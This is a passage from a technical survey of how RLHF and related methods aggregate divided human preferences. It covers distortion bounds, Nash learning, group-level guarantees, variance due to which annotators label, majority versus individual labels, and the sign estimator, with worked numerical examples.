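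RLHF's distortion also depends on how developers pair the candidates. Gölz and colleagues prove that it can be unbounded at any fixed β if the two candidates in a comparison are not drawn independently. Suppose, for example, that the responses form a chain and developers almost always compare each one with its neighbours. The model then fits the win rates between neighbours almost exactly, and each response can narrowly beat a neighbour with a higher average utility. The errors multiply along the chain, so the response with the highest score can be arbitrarily worse than the one at the other end.

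### Nash learning as a maximal lottery

Nash learning from human feedback uses win rates directly instead of first turning them into scores. It treats training as a game between two policies, both within the same KL limit. The first policy's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its response minus the probability that they prefer the other policy's response. Training looks for an equilibrium of this game, for example by letting a policy play against itself. At the equilibrium, no policy within the limit can beat the trained one on average.

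Without a KL limit, the result is a maximal lottery. The voting rule is the stated objective here, whereas in reward modelling the Borda rule is a by-product of fitting scores.

Suppose X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 70% of the time and Z beats X 55% of the time. Each response loses to one of the others, so the maximal lottery has to randomize among them. Each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. These margins are 40, 10 and 20 percentage points, so X gets 57%, Y 14% and Z 29%. Against this lottery, each response wins half the time. The randomness comes from the voting rule, whereas under random dictatorship it comes from the draw of annotators.

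To prove that Nash learning attains the best possible distortion, let π be the Nash policy and π* the permitted policy with the highest average utility.

1. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero, and π wins at least half the time against every permitted policy. One of these is π*.
2. By the linearization lemma, π's win rate against π* exceeds one half by at most H × AvgUtil(π) − L × AvgUtil(π*).
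3. This quantity is therefore at least zero, which gives AvgUtil(π*) / AvgUtil(π) ≤ H/L.

This bound, 2.53 at β = 5, holds for any reference policy and any KL limit, and it matches the lower bound for every rule that uses one comparison per person. The proof doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, so with unlimited labels the bound holds even if some pairs are oversampled or the pairs are dependent. The only property of the KL limit that the proof uses is that the permitted policies form a closed convex set, so the bound also holds for other measures of distance with this property, such as χ² divergence.

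In the three-response example at β = 5, Nash learning returns X when Y is out of reach, because X beats W 71% of the time. But it needs data on that pair, and only about five of 100,000 labels would compare X with W. A majority of five would favour the wrong response 15% of the time. The finite-sample bound reflects this problem, since with one comparison per person its main error term is proportional to 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the sampling probability of the rarest response. For open-ended text this probability is tiny, so in practice the method would have to generalize from similar pairs, which the theory doesn't cover.

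Nash learning doesn't help the minority in the running example either. At β = 5, B wins 50.7% of the labels, so without a KL limit Nash learning always returns B, which gives the same ratio of 2.22 as ordinary pooled training. That ratio is within Nash learning's guarantee of 2.53.

### Separate guarantees for groups of users

Nash learning's guarantee covers the average over the whole population, so a particular group can still do badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups that the developers name in advance. Each person still labels only one comparison, but the system has access to their group memberships and can give different people different lotteries.

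If the groups don't overlap, the developers could run Nash learning on each one. In the running example, wheelchair users would get A and everyone else would get B. Average utility would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, which is 45% higher than always returning A. A policy that depends on group membership can therefore beat any single lottery used for everyone, and its distortion for the whole population can be below 1.

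Groups usually overlap, though. A person can be over 60, a parent and a coffee expert, but the system can only give them one lottery. Training separately on every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K separate datasets. The method of Brodkey and colleagues, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), avoids this as follows:

- It maintains one lottery and one weight for each group. A user receives a weighted average of the lotteries of all their groups.
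- After each comparison, it updates every group that the annotator belongs to. It shifts each group's lottery towards responses that do well against what the annotator would have received, and gives more weight to groups whose own lotteries do better than that.
- The final policy averages the policies from all rounds of training.

With enough labels, distortion is at most H/L simultaneously for every group, measured against that group's own best lottery within the KL limit. The error in the comparisons shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of annotators in the group and grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Developers can also reduce this error by drawing one response in each pair from the current policy. According to the bound, with m responses, this lowers the number of labels needed for a given error by a factor of m/2.

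If group membership doesn't predict people's preferences, no method can improve on H/L in the worst case. If members of a group mostly agree, the guarantee is much better. Let R be the difference between the average utility that members would get from their individual favourites and the average utility of the group's best permitted lottery. With unlimited labels, GLHF then loses at most (H/L − 1) × R compared with that lottery. At β = 5 and R = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.03. When everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy can always return it, R is zero and the group's distortion approaches 1. Both groups in the running example meet this condition when there is no KL limit.

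Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They used the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison for each person in the training set, and measured welfare on the ratings of people held out from training. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Every policy had to stay within a KL divergence of 0.5 from a reference policy that served each coffee equally often, so none could serve one coffee more than about 73% of the time.

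The researchers also ran the method on six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. For these, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied the ratings under 16 different personas. The table gives the highest distortion among the groups, averaged over many runs:

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
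| Even reference policy, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

At a distortion of 1.28, the worst-served group gets about 78% of what its best lottery would provide, compared with about 93% at 1.08. The comparison with GLHF without groups shows that the improvement comes mainly from using group membership, not from the different training procedure.

For coffee, the even policy (last row), which ignored everyone's preferences, served its worst-off group better than Nash learning did. Nash learning raised average welfare but lowered it for several of the smaller groups. GLHF's advantage over no training was small for coffee, at 1.08 against 1.12. The even policy did much worse on the sky question, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

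These main results assume that annotators never make mistakes, which makes H/L infinite, so the theory guarantees nothing. At β = 4 the results were similar, with 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning on the coffee data. The guarantee is still very weak with about 3,000 annotators. The 95% bound allows another lottery to beat GLHF by a margin of about 0.85 out of a possible 1, on average over the whole population. Reducing this to 0.1 would take roughly 190,000 annotators, and more for the smaller groups. GLHF evidently performs better than the bound guarantees, at least on these data.

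Both studies are exploratory. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment, using a reserved tenth of the data, and had seen the coffee data before choosing them. The comparisons are simulations based on ratings, and choosing among four coffees is far simpler than generating text. The method also requires the system to know each user's groups at deployment. Someone who needs wheelchair access but hasn't told the system gets no benefit from a group for wheelchair users, and a minority that the developers didn't think of gets no guarantee.

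## How much trained models differ because of who labelled what

The bounds in earlier sections either average over the draw of annotators or assume so many labels that the draw no longer matters. Real datasets contain enough labels to make many outcomes predictable, but two developers who recruit different people from the same population can still end up with different models.

### Near-ties

Suppose 52% of people prefer response a to response b. Each annotator labels this pair once, and λ is so small that the policy always returns whichever response has more labels. If P is the probability that b gets more labels, two independent training runs return different responses with probability 2P(1 − P).

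| Labels | Chance that b leads | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 49.9% |
| 101 | 34% | 45% |
| 1,001 | 10% | 18% |
| 2,501 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 10,001 | 0.003% | 0.006% |

With 101 labels, the typical error in a's share is 5 points, which is larger than its 2-point lead over an even split. With 2,501 labels, the error is only 1 point. At a win rate of 60%, 101 labels are enough to reduce the chance of disagreement to about 4%.

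A larger λ makes the policy shift more gradually from one response to the other as the labels change. Near an even split, each percentage point of labels changes the policy's probability by about 1/λ points, or 10 points at λ = 0.1. At this λ, a policy trained on the exact 52% win rate would return response a 69% of the time. If response a happens to win 57% of the labels, the policy returns it 94% of the time, and if it wins 47%, only 23% of the time. Errors of the same size hardly matter when the vote is lopsided. For a response with an 80% win rate, the policy's probability is above 99.99% whether the labels show 75% or 85%.

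Runs therefore differ mostly on pairs that are nearly tied. If win rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100% and every pair had its own scores, two runs would disagree on about 6% of pairs with 101 labels per pair, and on a third of pairs with one label each.

Disagreement between two runs doesn't show which is better. In the running example at β = 5, A wins 49.3% of labels on average and comes out ahead in 9% of runs with 10,001 labels each, so two runs disagree 17% of the time. When they disagree, the run that puts A ahead has an average utility of 0.10, and the other, more typical run has 0.045.

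### Four sources of variation

The score gap that a reward model assigns to a pair of responses can vary for four reasons. The developers could have chosen other prompts and responses to label, or recruited other annotators. The same annotators could have answered differently. The training seed, which sets the random starting weights and the order of the data, could also have been different. The law of total variance splits the total accordingly:

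Var(gap) = V_items + V_annotators + V_noise + V_seed.

Each term averages over the sources to its right and measures how much the result still moves when its own source changes. For example,

V_annotators = E[ Var( E[gap | items, annotators] | items ) ].

The terms add up exactly to the total, but if the sources interact, the share assigned to each depends on the order of the terms. The sources would interact if some sets of labels made training more sensitive to the seed.

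For a single pair with its own scores, the annotator and noise terms have a simple form. Let pᵢ be the chance that annotator i picks a, and p the average of these chances, which is the win rate. The variance of one label is

p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)],

where Var(pᵢ) comes from the draw of the annotator and the rest from noise in the answer. In the running example, the draw accounts for 11% of this variance at β = 5 and 55% at β = 50. If annotators make no mistakes, it accounts for all of it. When most people barely care, most of the variation comes from answers that the same people might not repeat.

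In some datasets, the choice of items cannot be separated from the draw of annotators. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to write their own prompts for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, so replacing a participant also replaces the items. They found that some topics were more common among particular demographic groups, although people of varied backgrounds contributed to every topic. The same is true of Community Alignment after the first turn of each conversation, where replacing an annotator also replaces the prompts because annotators write all the later ones.

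### Many labels from few people

So far we have assumed that each label on a pair comes from a different person. In practice, one annotator may label hundreds or thousands of items with the same habits, such as favoring long answers, so their labels repeat some of the same information.

Suppose k annotators give c labels each. Let s² be the variance of one label around its item's win rate, and ρ the correlation between two such deviations from the same person. Each label is correlated with c − 1 others, so the variance of the average deviation is

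(s² / kc) × [1 + (c − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets shows how much clustering inflates the variance. With 100 annotators, 1,000 labels each and ρ = 0.05, it is 50.95, so the 100,000 labels carry as much information as about 1,960 labels from different people. Collecting a million labels from the same 100 people would raise this equivalent number to 1,996. It cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 2,000 here, because extra labels reduce the noise in people's answers but not the variance due to which people were chosen.

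The clustering just described can make two runs disagree even when the dataset is large. If all the labels concern one shared preference with a win rate of 52%, two runs with 100,000 labels disagree about 7% of the time with this clustering, but would practically never disagree if the labels were independent.

The formula applies to parameters that many labels share, such as a single weight for wheelchair access. If every prompt had its own scores and each annotator labelled a prompt at most once, clustering wouldn't change the variance of any single score, but it would make the errors correlated across prompts. For example, a pool with unusually many annotators who like bullet points would favour the bulleted response across many prompts.

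Equal workloads also give the lowest variance for a given number of annotators. When workloads differ, c becomes an average weighted by the number of labels each person gave, so a few prolific annotators can raise the variance considerably.

### How many annotators real datasets have

Zhang and colleagues give pool sizes for HH, PRISM and their own dataset, Community Alignment. The last two columns below show the results of applying the clustering formula to these figures, assuming equal workloads and using two illustrative values of ρ.

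| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Average per annotator | Equivalent independent labels, ρ = 0.01 | Equivalent independent labels, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | 10,800 | 2,270 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | 23,200 | 14,600 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | 142,000 | 55,700 |

PRISM has less than a sixth as many comparisons as HH. Yet at ρ = 0.05 it would carry over six times as much information about a widely shared habit or preference. (PRISM's total counts occasions on which a participant rated a set of two to four responses, so it contains more pairs than the table suggests.)

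The annotator count for HH needs some care. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) also gives about 115 and attributes the number to HH's original paper. That paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), describes a core of around 30 "select" workers who regularly received high-priority tasks, and a second group who worked less regularly and mainly tried to provoke harmful responses. If 30 people had supplied all the labels in equal amounts, the equivalent number at ρ = 0.05 would fall from 2,270 to about 600. *MixDPO* gives 3,196 annotators for Community Alignment instead of 3,603, but this difference would change little.

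Like HH, InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, relied on a small pool of annotators. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to provide feedback, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

In the running example, pool size matters even if each annotator supplies unlimited labels. Suppose one weight for wheelchair access covers all prompts, β = 5, and λ is close to 0. The policy returns A, the better response, if more than 11.2% of the pool use wheelchairs. That requires at least 5 wheelchair users in a pool of 40, or 13 in a pool of 115.

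| Annotators in the pool | Chance that the policy returns A | Chance that two pools disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37% | 47% |
| 115 | 36% | 46% |
| 1,500 | 7% | 13% |
| 3,603 | 0.9% | 1.8% |

With 115 people, one more or one fewer wheelchair user can change the response on every prompt, no matter how many labels the developers collect. The example is deliberately close to a tie, and most features of a response are presumably further from one.

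### Reward models trained on the same labels

Reward models can differ even when the annotators and their labels stay the same. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) fitted ten reward models to the same dataset of about 50,000 pairs, merged from HH, HelpSteer and other open sources. They scored the preferred responses in four benchmark sets with all ten models and calculated the variance of the ten scores for each response. The average variance was above 4 in every set, which is a standard deviation of about 2. For comparison, a score gap of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% win rate.

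Both the scores and the gaps between preferred and rejected responses varied substantially across models. The variation in gaps could affect the policy, whereas raising every response's score by the same amount would not. These variances don't measure how often two models rank the same pair differently.

The ten models are also not fully independent, because they share everything except their output layers. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one full model based on Gemma-2B, a small open language model. They then added nine more output layers, froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten output layers for half an epoch. With the rest frozen, the log-likelihood is a concave function of each output layer's weights, so with enough training all ten should make nearly the same predictions. Much of the measured spread may be left over from the random starting weights. Ten full training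 runs could differ by more or by less.

The last stage of training adds its own variation. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 80 times against the average of the ten reward models' scores. A larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward, rated 29% of the resulting policies below the untuned model. Strengthening the KL penalty for responses on which the ten models disagreed reduced this share to 5% without significantly changing the average score. All of these runs used the same labels, so the differences between them count toward the seed term.

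This remedy can't protect against an unlucky draw of annotators, because all ten models learn from the same draw. If a pool of 115 people in the running example includes 12 wheelchair users, any number of fully trained reward models will agree on B. The penalty for disagreement then has no effect, even though more than a third of other pools would have led to A. The theory behind the method also assumes that errors in the scores of different responses are independent, but annotators who label many items push many scores in the same direction.

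### Following raters from item to item

The harm from ignoring repeated raters is easier to measure in evaluation than in training. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulate two models by resampling real human ratings. One model answers like a fresh sample of raters. The other does too, but the researchers randomly alter a fixed share of its answers. They then calculate how many ratings a statistical test needs to show that the unaltered model is closer to human judgement.

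One of their datasets, DICES, is unusually complete because 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. The researchers could therefore resample it either by drawing new raters for each conversation, which treats all ratings as independent, or by drawing one set of raters and using their ratings for every conversation, which preserves each rater's habits.

With 30% of answers altered, 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 with separate draws and 0.045 when the researchers followed the raters. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.) With 20% altered, the p-value fell below the usual threshold of 0.05 at 25,000 ratings with separate draws, but was still above it at 50,000 when the researchers followed the raters.

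Pandita and colleagues' second comparison uses social media comments that raters judged for toxicity in batches of 20. With 30% of answers altered, keeping the batches together raised the required number of ratings from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for a measure based on the full distribution of answers. They tested only a few numbers of ratings, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase for accuracy could be between 2-fold and 10-fold.

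This is good evidence that treating a rater's answers as independent can make results look much more certain than they are. It doesn't give a value of ρ for preference labels, because the ratings concern safety and toxicity, and the requirements of a significance test don't translate directly into the variance of a reward model.

### An experiment that would isolate the annotator draw

Banerjee and colleagues never changed the labels, and Pandita and colleagues never trained a model. Their results therefore can't show whether a new set of annotators changes a language model more than a new seed does. Answering that takes an experiment that retrains the model on the same items with different people:

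1. Choose items that many annotators have already labelled, such as the 2,582 Community Alignment prompts with at least ten annotators each.
2. Draw a pool of people at random, and assign each item to one member of the pool who labelled it. Use that person's recorded answer as the only label.
3. Train a reward model and a policy, with the same seed and settings every time.
4. Repeat with new pools, and measure how much the score gaps vary on held-out pairs, how often the ranking flips, and how much the policy's probabilities change.

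The experimenters should sample annotators and keep all of each annotator's labels, rather than sample a new annotator for each item. Sampling separately for each item would break up the clustering of labels by annotator and probably understate the variation. Some pools will leave a few items without a label, so the pools must be large enough to make this rare, and comparisons between pools should use only the items labelled in both.

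Fixing the seed doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Changing one label alters every later training update, so two runs with the same seed can diverge for reasons that have little to do with the label's content. A better design is to train on each pool's labels with several seeds. The variance between pool averages, minus the seed variance divided by the number of seeds per pool, then estimates the variance due to the labels alone.

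Twenty pools with five seeds each would take 100 reward-model runs. Banerjee and colleagues trained their first full model in 51 hours on four GPUs, using about 20 times as many items as each of these runs would need. At the same speed per item, all 100 runs would take about 11 days on that machine, so an academic group could probably run the experiment, at least with small reward models.

The result would still combine the effect of which annotators were drawn with noise in their answers, because each recorded label reflects both. To separate them, the experimenters would have to ask some of the same people the same questions again, as in the earlier test of self-agreement. Comparing models trained on the first and second answers from the same annotators would show how much of the variation comes from noise, and subtracting that from the total would leave the effect of the draw.

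If annotators didn't label the same items, developers can still run a cruder test by resampling annotators with replacement, keeping all the labels from each annotator drawn, and retraining. In PRISM, this also changes the prompts, so the test measures the combined effect of which annotators and which items are drawn. Developers can't run this test on the public HH data, which don't record who gave each label.

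## More annotators per comparison

If a model depends too much on who labelled what, developers can ask several people to label each comparison. They can then train on all of the labels or only on the majority label for each comparison. Training on all of them keeps the same voting rule but makes it less noisy, while training on the majority label changes the rule.

### Keeping every label

Suppose k independently drawn annotators judge a pair on which response a has win rate p, and all k labels enter the training set. The expected share of labels for a is still p, so the expected log-likelihood peaks where it did with one label per pair. Only the variance of the share changes, from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p)/k. At a win rate of 60%, the typical error is 49 percentage points with one label, 24 with four and 15 with ten. (For a preference that many comparisons share, the extra labels help much only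 if they come from new people.)

The target stays the same only if every pair has the same number of labels. HelpSteer2 has three to five labels per pair, so a pair with five counts five thirds as much as a pair with three. If developers request extra labels wherever the first annotators disagree, those pairs gain weight, and the fit can shift no matter how much data there is. Dividing each label's weight by the number of labels on its pair prevents this.

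### Replacing the labels with their majority

A majority vote exaggerates a response's lead. If response a has a 60% win rate, it wins 64.8% of majority votes with three annotators, 68.3% with five and 98% with 101. A reward model trained on the majority verdicts fits these percentages instead of the win rates. If the pairs are balanced, its scores rank responses by a Borda score calculated from the verdicts. As the number of annotators k grows, every majority win counts as 1 and every majority loss as 0. The Borda score then becomes the share of rivals that a response beats by majority, which is its Copeland score divided by the number of rivals.

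The earlier profile with three responses shows the change. Of the population, 60% rank X > Y > Z and 40% rank Y > Z > X, and nobody makes mistakes. The table gives each response's average share of verdicts if the developers poll many separate groups of k annotators on every pair:

| Annotators per verdict | X | Y | Z | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.200 | Y |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.176 | Y |
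| 5 | 0.683 | 0.659 | 0.159 | X |
| Very many | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | X |

Y leads at first because it beats Z unanimously, while X beats both rivals by only 60 to 40. The majority vote discards the size of these margins, and five annotators per comparison are enough to put X ahead.

Neither order is right in general. If the 60% value X at 1 and Y at 0.9, and the 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1, the average utility is 0.6 for X and 0.94 for Y. But if the 60% value Y at only 0.1 and the 40% value it at 0.2, Y's average is 0.14, while X's is still 0.6. The rankings, and so the labels, can be the same in both cases.

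Majority voting can also reverse the sign of a weight that a model shares across prompts. Suppose one weight covers wheelchair access for three cities, and the accessible itinerary wins 55%, 55% and 10% of the individual labels. If the model is trained on all the labels, the accessible itinerary wins 40% on average, so the fitted weight is negative. If it is instead trained on majority votes among many annotators, the accessible itinerary wins in two of the three cities, so the weight is positive.

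With an even number of annotators, votes can tie. If developers break ties by flipping a coin, a vote among four people has the same chance of each outcome as a vote among three. MultiPref's fourth label would then add nothing to the majority verdict, although it would still add information if developers kept the individual labels.

### Arguments over majority labels

*BalancedDPO* (2025) uses majority labels, but the voters are several reward models rather than people. It argues that when two of them disagree about a pair, their gradients, the adjustments that each label makes to the model during training, can cancel and stall the optimization. A majority vote is supposed to restore a clear direction.

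But cancellation is often the correct result. With equal numbers of opposing labels, the gradients cancel when the two responses have the same score, which is how a reward model represents a tie. If the scores differ, the combined gradient moves them closer together. The case of two opposing voters also gives the argument little support, since a majority vote between them is a tie.

Majority labels discard how divided the annotators were. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) measures a model's error on each pair as the squared difference between its predicted win rate and the actual win rate, p. A model that always gives the majority's answer with certainty has an error of at least min{p², (1 − p)²}. For a 60% win rate this is 0.16, and more data does not reduce it. In experiments on four preference datasets, combinations of only two to four weak reward models did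 better than this limit. The limit applies only to models that give all-or-nothing answers. A single Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% for one pair exactly if its training labels still show the split.

Majority labels make more sense if dissent is error, and in that case a weighted vote can be better still. In older work on simulated robots, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, had 7, 11 or 15 simulated users judge each pair of movements, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. Their method estimates each user's reliability from patterns of agreement and gives reliable users more weight. Its labels were usually more accurate than majority labels when error rates varied widely. The simulations assume that most users share one goal and differ mainly in how carefully they judge it. Applied to people with different tastes, the same method would give less weight to a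 consistent minority. (It can flag such a minority as a separate group, but the developers still have to decide what to do with it.)

### When majority labels have no best fit

Majority votes among many annotators often leave the reward model without a finite best fit. In the profile above, X wins every verdict, so the likelihood keeps rising as X's score moves further above the others. Y's score also rises without bound relative to Z's. In the limit, the policy returns X every time, whatever the value of λ. Developers who planned to preserve disagreement by using λ = 1 could not do so, because the majority votes would already have removed it from the labels.

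A finite fit requires that each group win at least one verdict against the other for every way of splitting the responses into two groups. If one response beats every other by majority, there is no finite fit. With three responses, a finite fit is possible only if the majorities form a cycle, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and the three scores are then equal. Four responses can have finite, unequal scores if two of them win two majority verdicts each and the other two win one each.

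The small penalty on large scores mentioned earlier would again give a best fit, but the penalty, rather than the annotators, would then determine the gap between the scores and how strongly the policy favours X.

This problem is much less common when the individual labels are kept, because one dissenting label on a pair stops its gap from growing forever. It can still occur with only a few annotators. Four annotators all agree 66% of the time on a pair with a 90% win rate, and if each prompt has its own scores, the gap for that prompt is then infinite again.

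### More certainty about the wrong response

Extra labels for a comparison can all be kept or be replaced by the majority label, but neither approach removes distortion. Keeping them all reduces the error in the win rates, but the bounds on pooled training already assume exact win rates. Using the majority label leads to Copeland's rule, which has the same upper bound on distortion as Borda, 5.07 at β = 5.

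In the running example at β = 5, A is the better response but wins only 49.3% of individual labels. The table shows the effect of replacing individual labels with majority verdicts, assuming an even reference policy and enough verdicts to estimate A's share exactly.

| Annotators per verdict | A's share of verdicts | How often the policy returns A at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 43% |
| 5 | 48.8% | 38% |
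| 101 | 44.7% | 11% |
| 1,001 | 34% | 0.1% |
| 15,401 | 5% | almost never |

The middle column is also A's chance of winning a single vote among that many people. It takes about 15,400 annotators to be 95% certain of choosing B. A team that measured progress by how reproducible its results were would see steady improvement as it added annotators, while average utility fell from 0.072 towards 0.045.

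If the developers keep all labels instead, A's share stays at 49.3% and the policy at λ = 0.1 still returns A for 43% of requests. The minority does better than it would with majority labels, but only because λ is large enough to preserve a near-tie. As λ approaches 0, both methods return B every time.

Majority verdicts also waste labels when the goal is to find out which side of a near-tie the population is on. The verdict of three annotators gives about as much information as 2.25 separate labels, and that of five about as much as 3.5. For large groups, the equivalent number of separate labels approaches 64% of the number of annotators.

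Majority labels can still lower the worst-case loss in one setting. When λ = 1 and the reference policy is even, a model trained on many verdicts from groups of five chooses between two responses with the same probabilities as a vote among five random people. Its metric distortion is about 2, compared with 3 for individual labels. This benefit depends on small groups and little exaggeration.

### The sign estimator

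It is possible to aim for majority verdicts without collecting several labels per comparison. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, do this by changing the loss function. Ordinary training maximises Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). Their method instead maximises

Σ sign(r(winner) − r(loser)),

which counts how many labels the scores get right and ignores the size of the gap. On a pair that 60% of people decide the same way, the best choice is to side with the 60%, however small the score difference. When similar comparisons share weights, the model can learn the majority's side from single labels on many pairs.

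With unrestricted scores and balanced pairs, this amounts to Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. In the profile above, it gives X > Y > Z, the same ranking that majority labels give.

The guarantee concerns average utility. Write t for the average utility of a minus that of b, and D for the amount by which one person's own gap differs from t. Then

p(a beats b) = E[ σ(β × (t + D)) ],

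with the expectation over people. Suppose D is symmetric, so that for everyone whose gap exceeds the average by some amount, someone else's falls short by the same amount. At t = 0 the two people's choice probabilities add up to 1, and the win rate is exactly one half. Raising t raises everybody's chance of picking a. The majority therefore always sides with the response that has the higher average utility, and scores that match all the majority verdicts rank responses by average utility.

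Aouad and colleagues state the assumption for each response separately, requiring people's utilities for it to be symmetric around their mean. That is not enough for the proof, which needs symmetric differences between two responses. Take three equal groups:

| Group | Utility of a | Utility of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

Each response is worth 0 to a third of people, 0.5 to another third and 1 to the rest, so its utilities are symmetric around an average of 0.5. Yet two thirds of people prefer b, and at β = 5 response a wins only 38% of labels. With a small bonus, a would be better on average but still lose the vote. Their result for utilities that are linear in features doesn't have this gap, because it requires the whole vector of people's weights to be symmetric around its mean, which makes all the differences in utility symmetric too.

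### Why symmetry avoids the impossibility

The lower bound on distortion relies on populations in which a few people strongly prefer one response and many people slightly prefer the other. Symmetry rules out such populations. In the running example, wheelchair users have a gap of 1 in favour of A, 0.945 above the average of 0.055. A symmetric population would need another 10% whose gap is 0.945 below the average, which means they strongly prefer B. If the remaining 80% had the average gap, A would win 55.5% of labels at β = 5, and the majority would choose correctly.

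The actual population has no such opposing group, so the sign estimator returns B, just as ordinary training does. The impossibility result still holds for populations in general, but the theorem doesn't cover the populations that cause it. Aouad and colleagues call the assumption mild and point out that a standard economic model with normally distributed preferences satisfies it. The assumption seems far from mild for accessibility features or other strong minority needs. One binary label per person can't confirm that the assumption holds, because different distributions of utility can produce the same win rates.

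The paper's introductory example also falls outside the theorem. In it, at least 70% of people slightly prefer one option, and the rest strongly prefer the other. Ordinary training favors the majority's option, and the sign estimator would too, because both methods follow the majority when there are only two options.

The sign estimator improves on ordinary training when many comparisons share weights. If the feature differences between responses are normally distributed, ordinary training finds a weighted average of people's preferences in which those with strong preferences count for less. Aouad and colleagues give an example with two features. Half the population has weights (2, −1) and the other half has (0, 1), so the population is symmetric about its mean, (1, 0). Ordinary training counts the first group about two thirds as much as the second because the first group's choices are more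 predictable. The fitted weights therefore give the second feature a positive weight, although its mean weight is zero, and point about 13 degrees away from the mean. The sign estimator recovers the right direction with enough data.

It needs more data to do so. In the linear case, the proven bound on the angular error shrinks as n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many labels. The new loss is also computationally hard to optimize exactly in general, and the researchers replace the sign function with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training.

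### Tests with simulated people

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 "digital twins", language-model personas each based on a real American's answers to about 500 interview questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer either response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted linear utilities to these probabilities, treated these utilities as the truth and drew simulated labels from them. They did not impose symmetry.

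With 200,000 labels, the angle between the fitted weights and the true mean was 63 degrees under ordinary training and 41 under the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which the model disagreed with average utility fell from 11.6% to 8.2%, a 29% reduction, which is less than the 40% reported in the paper's text. When the researchers increased the variance of the personas' preferences twelvefold, the share was 18.2% under ordinary training and 11.2% under the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts annotators into two, three or five types, even though that method uses their identities and the sign estimator doesn't.

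These results suggest that the method can help even without exact symmetry. However, all the personas are the same language model with different instructions, and their choice probabilities differ by only 10 percentage points on average. A model that understates real differences between people would probably leave out the small minorities with strong preferences, which cause the most trouble. An error of 41 degrees is still large, although it evidently affects the typical pair less than the angle suggests.

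### Spreading a fixed number of labels

Extra labels on one comparison usually mean fewer comparisons. Suppose the developers want to estimate how often people favour some feature, such as a bulleted list, and the win rate varies from one comparison to another with variance V. Let W be the average of p(1 − p) within comparisons. With a budget of B labels, k on each comparison, the variance of the estimate is

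V / (B/k) + W / B = (kV + W) / B.

For a fixed number of labels, the variance is always lowest with one annotator per comparison (k = 1). When V = 0.04 and W = 0.20, 12,000 labels at three per comparison give as much information as 9,000 labels on separate comparisons, and at ten per comparison as much as 4,800. This is because a second label on the same comparison reduces only the noise from annotators, while a label on a new one also reduces the noise from which comparisons the developers happened to choose.

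If preparing a new comparison costs as much as collecting a label, the best k becomes √(W/V), or about 2.2 with these numbers.

Older experiments on other tasks support the simple version. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) used 12,000 labels to label either 12,000 examples once each or 4,000 examples by majority vote of three. They trained three models on four tasks: detecting offensive language, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment and answering questions about news articles. Majority labels gave the worst results of any method tested for every task and model. The average score fell from 81.5 to 80.4 on offensive language and from 58.7 to 56.9 on the sentence-pair task.

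As a compromise, Chen and colleagues also tried labelling 10,000 examples once, training a model, and using the remaining 2,000 labels on the 1,000 examples whose labels looked most likely to be wrong. The best version scored 81.6 and 59.1 on the same two tasks, slightly above single labels. In preference data, the labels that look wrong may be on examples where people disagree, so this cleaning could remove minority votes.

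The same question arises in evaluating finished systems. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages from professional translators, with three people rating each item. They simulated repeated evaluations and checked whether every significant difference between translation systems in one evaluation had the same direction in another. Rating n documents once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice. They caution that their raters were experts, and that other tasks may have a different balance between rater noise and differences among items.

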